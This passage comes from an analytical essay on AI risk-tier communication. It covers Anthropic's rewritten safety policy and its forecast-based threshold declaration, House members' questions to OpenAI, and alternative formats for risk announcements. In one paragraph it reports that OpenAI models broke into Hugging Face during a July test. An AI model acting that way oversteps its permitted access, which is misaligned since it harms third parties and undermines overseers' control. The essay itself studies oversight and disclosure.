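Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite, mainly because they thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that broke such a promise would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps regulatory intervention. Keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. Williams and Freund think a company that called the risk unacceptable in a Risk Report but still justified a release would not "trigger the same reaction".

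They also worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and it must get outside review only in narrow circumstances. They thought it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff, or board approval before releasing a sufficiently capable model. They also argued that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

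Williams and Freund defend the rewrite by comparing it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its competitors. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Williams and Freund prefer that it drop the promise and explain why, since they had always doubted that it would pause. They also welcome Risk Reports that cover some models used only inside the company and give reasons for going ahead.

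This defence is persuasive if the company uses its new freedom to report bad news. In August it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", which is some evidence that it does. But Williams and Freund's point about public reaction still holds. A graded report preserves differences of degree that a pause would hide, but people can ignore a change from "very low" to "low" more easily than a halt in training.

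### A threshold met by expectation

The new policy kept a threshold for AI systems that greatly speed up research. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026) compared successive versions of the prospectus in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the date of the second version.

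| Date | Document | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | First prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold; it had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| 9 November | Report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
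| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible because Anthropic based its 10 November determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. The threshold can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, and Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2 is close to that. The second is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which the company may "observe or expect", provided that AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend is likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

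Anthropic did not invent the test of expectation for the occasion. Its policy of May 2025 already counted a doubling that it had "observed or projected", and gave a calculation. From 2018 to 2024, the effective computing power behind the best models grew about 35-fold a year. Anthropic attributed 4.2-fold growth to more computing, 2.8-fold to better algorithms and 3-fold to improvements made after the main training:

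4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35.

At 35-fold growth a year, effective computing power increases 1,225-fold in two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Doubling the pace therefore meant achieving a roughly thousandfold increase in one year, not doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic corrected that misreading in April 2026 after readers found the wording ambiguous.

Acting on a forecast makes sense because by the time test scores show that progress has accelerated, the research behind them is finished, and safeguards that take months to build will be late. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration until after it had happened. A threshold that takes forecasts into account gives early warning, as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds do.

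Outsiders can check an expectation much less easily than an observation. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not state in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts but could not publish them because Anthropic had redacted them. Anthropic said the redacted material could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at twice the pace of progress expected without much help from AI, and the published evidence on observed progress is close to that threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But AI may already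 have been speeding up research during that earlier period, so METR's figure can't show by itself whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

Anthropic had stated that it was relying on expectations, but news readers who heard that it had met a threshold for doubled progress could easily have assumed that METR had measured the doubling. Five days before the announcement, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. It gave the narrower finding, about "well specified tasks", further down.

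The Chinese technology site DoNews had covered the first amendment more carefully. The headline of its article, 杨 (2026), *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, means that Anthropic "may soon reach" the threshold, and the text adds that the company had not found that any current model exceeded it. The article also points out that through such disclosures Anthropic supports its claim to a technical lead and warns investors that safety limits could slow its business. A company selling shares has reasons both to exaggerate its progress and to warn investors about anything that might hurt them later, so the share sale does not show which way the statement is biased.

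Under the old policy, declaring this threshold reached would have required, at a minimum, security against theft by states. Under the new one, Anthropic is committed to its own plans, part of which it had already carried out. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October Anthropic completed one of the measures linked to the threshold, a system meant to find jailbreaks at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. It had launched its ambitious security research projects by April. The November declaration therefore required much less of Anthropic than it would have a year earlier. That fits Anthropic's argument that triggers with demanding requirements discourage declarations, but it also means this declaration forced little immediate change. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

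### What members of Congress asked OpenAI

Politicians can also use a company's tiers to ask whether it followed its own rules. On 10 August 2026, 29 members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman about the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face during a test in July. Their many questions included how OpenAI had classified those models under its Preparedness Framework, at what level and on what date, and who had made the decision. They also asked which safeguards the classification required and whether OpenAI had put them in place before the test began.

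These questions use a tier for its purpose, which is to trigger duties, rather than as a measure of how dangerous a model is. The answer depends on both the level and the date of the rating. The break-in happened during a test, and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that stage only for Critical models, so a High rating might have required little. If OpenAI assigned the rating only after the test, it would have come too late to require anything.

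The members were less precise elsewhere in the letter, where they described a model that OpenAI released in February as "high risk" for cybersecurity, substituting risk for capability as several of the August headlines did. Their complaint about that model does not depend on the wording. They said OpenAI left out safeguards against misaligned behaviour because the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for long periods. Yet OpenAI had acknowledged in the same month that it had no robust tests for that ability. If the members are right, OpenAI treated an ability it could not properly measure as absent, whereas a precautionary rule would have required the safeguards because of the same lack of evidence.

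## Ways to state an AI risk tier, compared

A developer could answer many of the questions that members of Congress put to OpenAI before anyone had to ask them, by writing its announcement differently. Five changes might help:

| Change | Misreading it addresses | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number or range beside each word | Readers give "low" very different values | The figure looks more exact than it is | The developer has an estimate worth printing |
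| Fewer levels | Readers see a step where nothing has changed | Outsiders cannot see a model approaching a threshold | Outsiders care more about duties than about trends |
| Levels named for the action they require | Capability becomes risk | The name hides the evidence | The same level always requires the same action |
| Separate lines for capability, confidence, safeguards and residual risk | Capability becomes risk, and "may" becomes "does" | Length | People read past the first line |
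| A short summary written to be quoted | The headline drops the hedge | Most of the detail goes missing | Journalists will copy it |

### Fewer levels, or better names

OpenAI has already cut its levels to two. This makes it easier to read "below High" as "safe", although the model below High in the worked example was more dangerous than a High model with strong safeguards. The redesigned public alert scales offer little evidence that people understand a scale better when it has fewer levels.

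Tier names that state the required action would prevent more misreadings. OpenAI could call High "safeguards required before release" and Critical "safeguards required during development", which roughly matches its framework. Few people would paraphrase either name as "critical risk". Congress could also have seen from the names whether OpenAI's rules required safeguards during the July test.

A tier named after the action it requires doesn't show whether that action is a precaution or a response to a proven danger. The name also stops fitting when the action differs between risk areas or changes over time. A High rating requires OpenAI to do more in cybersecurity than in AI self-improvement, and if Anthropic had named a level "pause training", it would have had to rename it in February 2026.

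More fundamentally, the required action may not be enough. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that rules of the form "if the model has this ability, add these safeguards" never measure the risk itself. Nobody can then say how far the safeguards reduce it.

### Separate lines and a sentence to quote

Separate lines would take developers little extra work, at least at OpenAI, which already writes one internal report on capabilities and another on safeguards. They would also show when a company has no estimate of residual risk, because it would have to leave that line blank or fill it with a phrase such as "sufficiently minimised".

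The European Union's code of practice already calls for part of this from developers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that the code accepts risk estimates in words or numbers. One of the code's examples pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and another pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. But the code also gives "critical" as an example of a risk score, while OpenAI uses the same word for capability. A company could therefore rate one model Critical in its own framework and "moderate" in its European paperwork without contradicting itself.

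Four lines will not fit in a headline, so the developer also needs one sentence that can stand alone. In August 2026, OpenAI could have written, "Our tests can't yet tell whether Astra is Critical, so we are adding safeguards now." That sentence covers confidence and action, and a journalist could shorten it without making it false. But it leaves out residual risk, and a company that chooses which fact gets quoted will be tempted to pick a flattering one.

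### The objection to numbers

The main objection to printing a probability is that nobody has a validated frequency for catastrophic AI harm, so any figure would look more exact than it is. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create "a false sense of precision", especially when people use them to compare different fields or to allocate resources. They note that there is no relevant historical data for loss of control over AI, and they list how to present AI risk estimates among the field's unsolved problems.

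Engineers usually combine a hazard's probability with its severity, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says the severity of an existential catastrophe "would appear to be infinite". Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so a one-in-ten risk and a one-in-a-billion risk would be rated equally bad. This is a good reason not to multiply probability by severity, but a developer can still state each on its own line.

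A developer can answer the charge of false precision by giving a range. Suppose the developer in the worked example replaces its three figures with ranges: 45–80% that the model has the ability, 2–12.5% that someone makes a serious attempt in the year, and 0.5–8% that the safeguards fail. Multiplying the low ends gives about one in 22,000, and the high ends give one in 125.

That range is too wide, because three independent estimates are unlikely to be all too low or all too high at once. If each range covers the same share of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their widths combine as

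√(0.58² + 1.83² + 2.77²) ≈ 3.37,

where 0.58, for example, is the natural logarithm of 80/45. The top of the combined range is then e^3.37, or about 29, times the bottom. It runs from about one in 9,000 to one in 300, around the original estimate of six in 10,000.

A range like that is hard to mistake for a measurement, and it still excludes one in ten and one in a million, either of which some reader might call "low". But experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people may not notice how wide the range is.

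Another option is to state where the number came from. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models a race between three AI companies, uses a 75% chance of catastrophe if they develop AI at full speed and 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Both numbers are scenario inputs rather than forecasts, and they come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The paper is explicit about this, lists each number's origin in a table, and repeats the analysis with 25% in place of 75%. The 21.5% that Saeri and colleagues reported for dangerous capabilities is an average of what experts believed, so giving only the percentages would make the two papers' figures look like the same kind of evidence.

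### What quantitative risk models have produced

A developer can also calculate a number from parts that other people can check. An early attempt, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), asked experts to estimate the probability of a single step in a risk model. They put it at 25% without AI and 30–35% with the AI models of the time.

Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. These four factors give an expected yearly loss. They first estimated the loss without AI, then asked how each factor would change once AI could solve test problems of a given difficulty.

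Nine of the 43 human experts invited gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other scenarios, the researchers relied on simulated experts, copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five invented professional backgrounds.

With the AI of autumn 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing. They fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall probably came from their uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates. Such ranges leave out rare but enormous losses. If an attack has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $100 million, the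 average loss is $10.9 million, but an estimator who overlooks the rare case will put it at $1 million.

Ranges can mislead for the same reason. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' average was above the range containing the middle half of their estimated outcomes. A developer that published only that range would leave out the disasters most people want to know about.

The human and simulated experts also disagreed about how much AI raised the total risk, in places by more than a factor of ten. Their probability estimates were close, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound, so if all three quantities in the model were 70% lower, the expected loss would be 37 times lower.

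Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they defend publishing them because specific figures let experts see "exactly where they disagree", which arguing over the word "low" does not. This is a strong argument for showing the parts of an estimate, but less so for putting the total in an announcement.

The risk models also work best for cybercrime, where the objection to numbers is weakest. Cybercrime happens constantly, so there is some record to start from, even though attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet. Nobody has a comparable record for an AI-assisted pandemic. The estimates also go out of date quickly. The best AI in the study solved 55% of the problems on one of its two tests. The researchers also modelled a hypothetical AI that could solve every problem on both tests. The estimated losses in that scenario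 were much higher, and it is probably a better guide to the AI models of late 2026.

### How the International AI Safety Report words uncertainty

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing AI has to the IPCC's reports, and it mostly uses words rather than numbers. Governments commissioned it after a summit in 2023, and more than 100 experts contributed. It does give numbers for some inputs to AI progress. For example, the median forecast is that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030, and the efficiency of algorithms improves about threefold a year, with anything from twofold to sixfold possible.

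Bengio and colleagues give no such figures for the gravest harms. They describe loss of control as having "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", and write that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts think it implausible, while others think it likely enough to "merit attention", which could mean 1% or 50%. Bengio and colleagues also present four scenarios for AI progress by 2030, from stagnation to systems that match people at most mental work, and call all four plausible without ranking them.

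This choice is defensible, since the report itself lists the lack of "uncertainty estimation" about loss of control as a gap in the evidence. The report does keep likelihood separate from severity. It also handles precautionary classification well, giving the ability, the state of the evidence and the action in one sentence, which says that several companies released models with additional safeguards after testing "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices.

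Journalists can also easily miss a hedge that is left out of a report's executive summary. The statement that experts disagree about loss of control appears in the key points at the start of the section on that subject, but not in the executive summary's paragraph about it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* repeated the statement. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* said that "the risk of loss of control still exists", which sounds like a danger from today's systems, although the executive summary had said that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. Two articles are weak evidence, however.

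The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), from a panel that Bengio co-chairs, uses similar language. It warns that risk management is falling behind AI's capabilities in a way that "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. The second phrase, like "cannot rule out", would be true at almost any probability. The panel also refers to developers' "internally defined risk thresholds", although most of these concern capability, and headline writers are unlikely to distinguish the two terms more carefully than a scientific panel does.

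### One announcement in three formats

In the invented announcement at the start, the developer could not rule out the High tier for biology, promised that tier's safeguards and called the remaining risk low. Here it is with ranges beside the words:

> Our new model may reach the High tier for biology (45–80% likely). We will release it with the safeguards this tier requires, and we judge the remaining risk of severe harm over the next year to be low (1 in 9,000 to 1 in 300).

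With a level named for its action, it becomes:

> Our new model is at the level "release only with bioweapon safeguards". We have installed those safeguards and will release the model on Monday.

The last version has separate lines under a sentence written to be quoted:

> We don't know whether our new model can give someone with only basic training real help in making biological weapons, so we are releasing it with extra safeguards. We think it 45–80% likely that it can, but our tests did not settle the matter. We screen conversations for weapons-related content and restrict access to some biology features. With these safeguards in place, our staff and outside advisers put the chance of an attack that kills thousands, with the model's help, at 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 300 over the next year. There are no past cases to check this estimate against.

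| What a reader could infer | Ranges | Action name | Separate lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has the ability | Perhaps (45–80%), if the reader knows what High means | No | Perhaps (45–80%) |
| What the developer must do | Only by looking up the tier | Yes | Yes, from the summary and the safeguards line |
| How likely severe harm is | Yes | No | Yes |
| How bad "severe" is | No | No | Yes |
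| Where the figures come from | No | No figures given | Yes |

The version with ranges could make one misreading worse. Someone who confuses capability with risk might read 80% as the chance of an attack, which is about 240 times the top of the developer's range. The original wording had no number to misread this way. Journalists may also prefer the more alarming end of a range, so "1 in 300" would probably be quoted more often than "1 in 9,000".

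The action name prevents that mistake because it gives no probabilities. It is enough for someone checking whether the company followed its rules, but a legislator deciding whether those rules are strict enough would learn almost nothing from it.

Separate lines give the most information and put each number next to what it measures, so they are best for anyone who reads the whole announcement. But many people will see only the opening sentence, which leaves out how likely an attack is. "We don't know" also resembles the admissions of doubt that made advisers slightly less popular in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments, so a company's press office may resist it.

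### An experiment to choose between them

These judgments are guesses about readers, but researchers could test them fairly cheaply by randomly assigning people to read the original announcement or one of the three rewrites. Within each group, half would read about a High model with strong safeguards and half about a High model with weak ones, which made the risk twenty times as large in the worked example. If a format merely calmed or alarmed everyone, its readers would not distinguish between the two cases.

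Each reader would put the announcement away and write a headline and a 50-word account for someone who had not seen it. A second group would read only those accounts, one each. This stage matters because many people learn about a tier secondhand, and in the retelling chains facts disappeared faster than impressions did. It also reduces the problem of copying, because the second group will see "1 in 300" only if a first reader thought it worth including.

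Both groups would answer the same questions:

- Does the developer say that the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, that it can't, or that nobody knows?
- What chance does the developer give of a severe attack in the next year? (Answer as "1 in …".)
- What must the developer do before it releases the model?

The researchers would need to fix the scoring in advance, for example by counting a probability as correct if it is within a factor of ten of the developer's estimate. For the formats that state no number, they would use the estimate behind the invented announcement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need

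(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

people per format in each group. With four formats and two groups, that is about 3,100 people, and more if the researchers correct for making several comparisons.

Developers should use the second group's answers to choose a format for public announcements. If separate lines work better than the original for first readers but not after retelling, developers should keep them for technical documents and focus on the opening sentence. If the action name does best on the question about duties and worst on the one about probability, a developer could use it as the tier's name and print the probability on its own line.

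Journalists, legislative staff and AI models should also write some of the accounts, since they do much of the retelling in practice. Hart and colleagues recommended that studies of this kind include decision-makers. For an AI tier, the researchers could ask officials whether they would allow the release, then check whether those who read about the weak safeguards refused more often.
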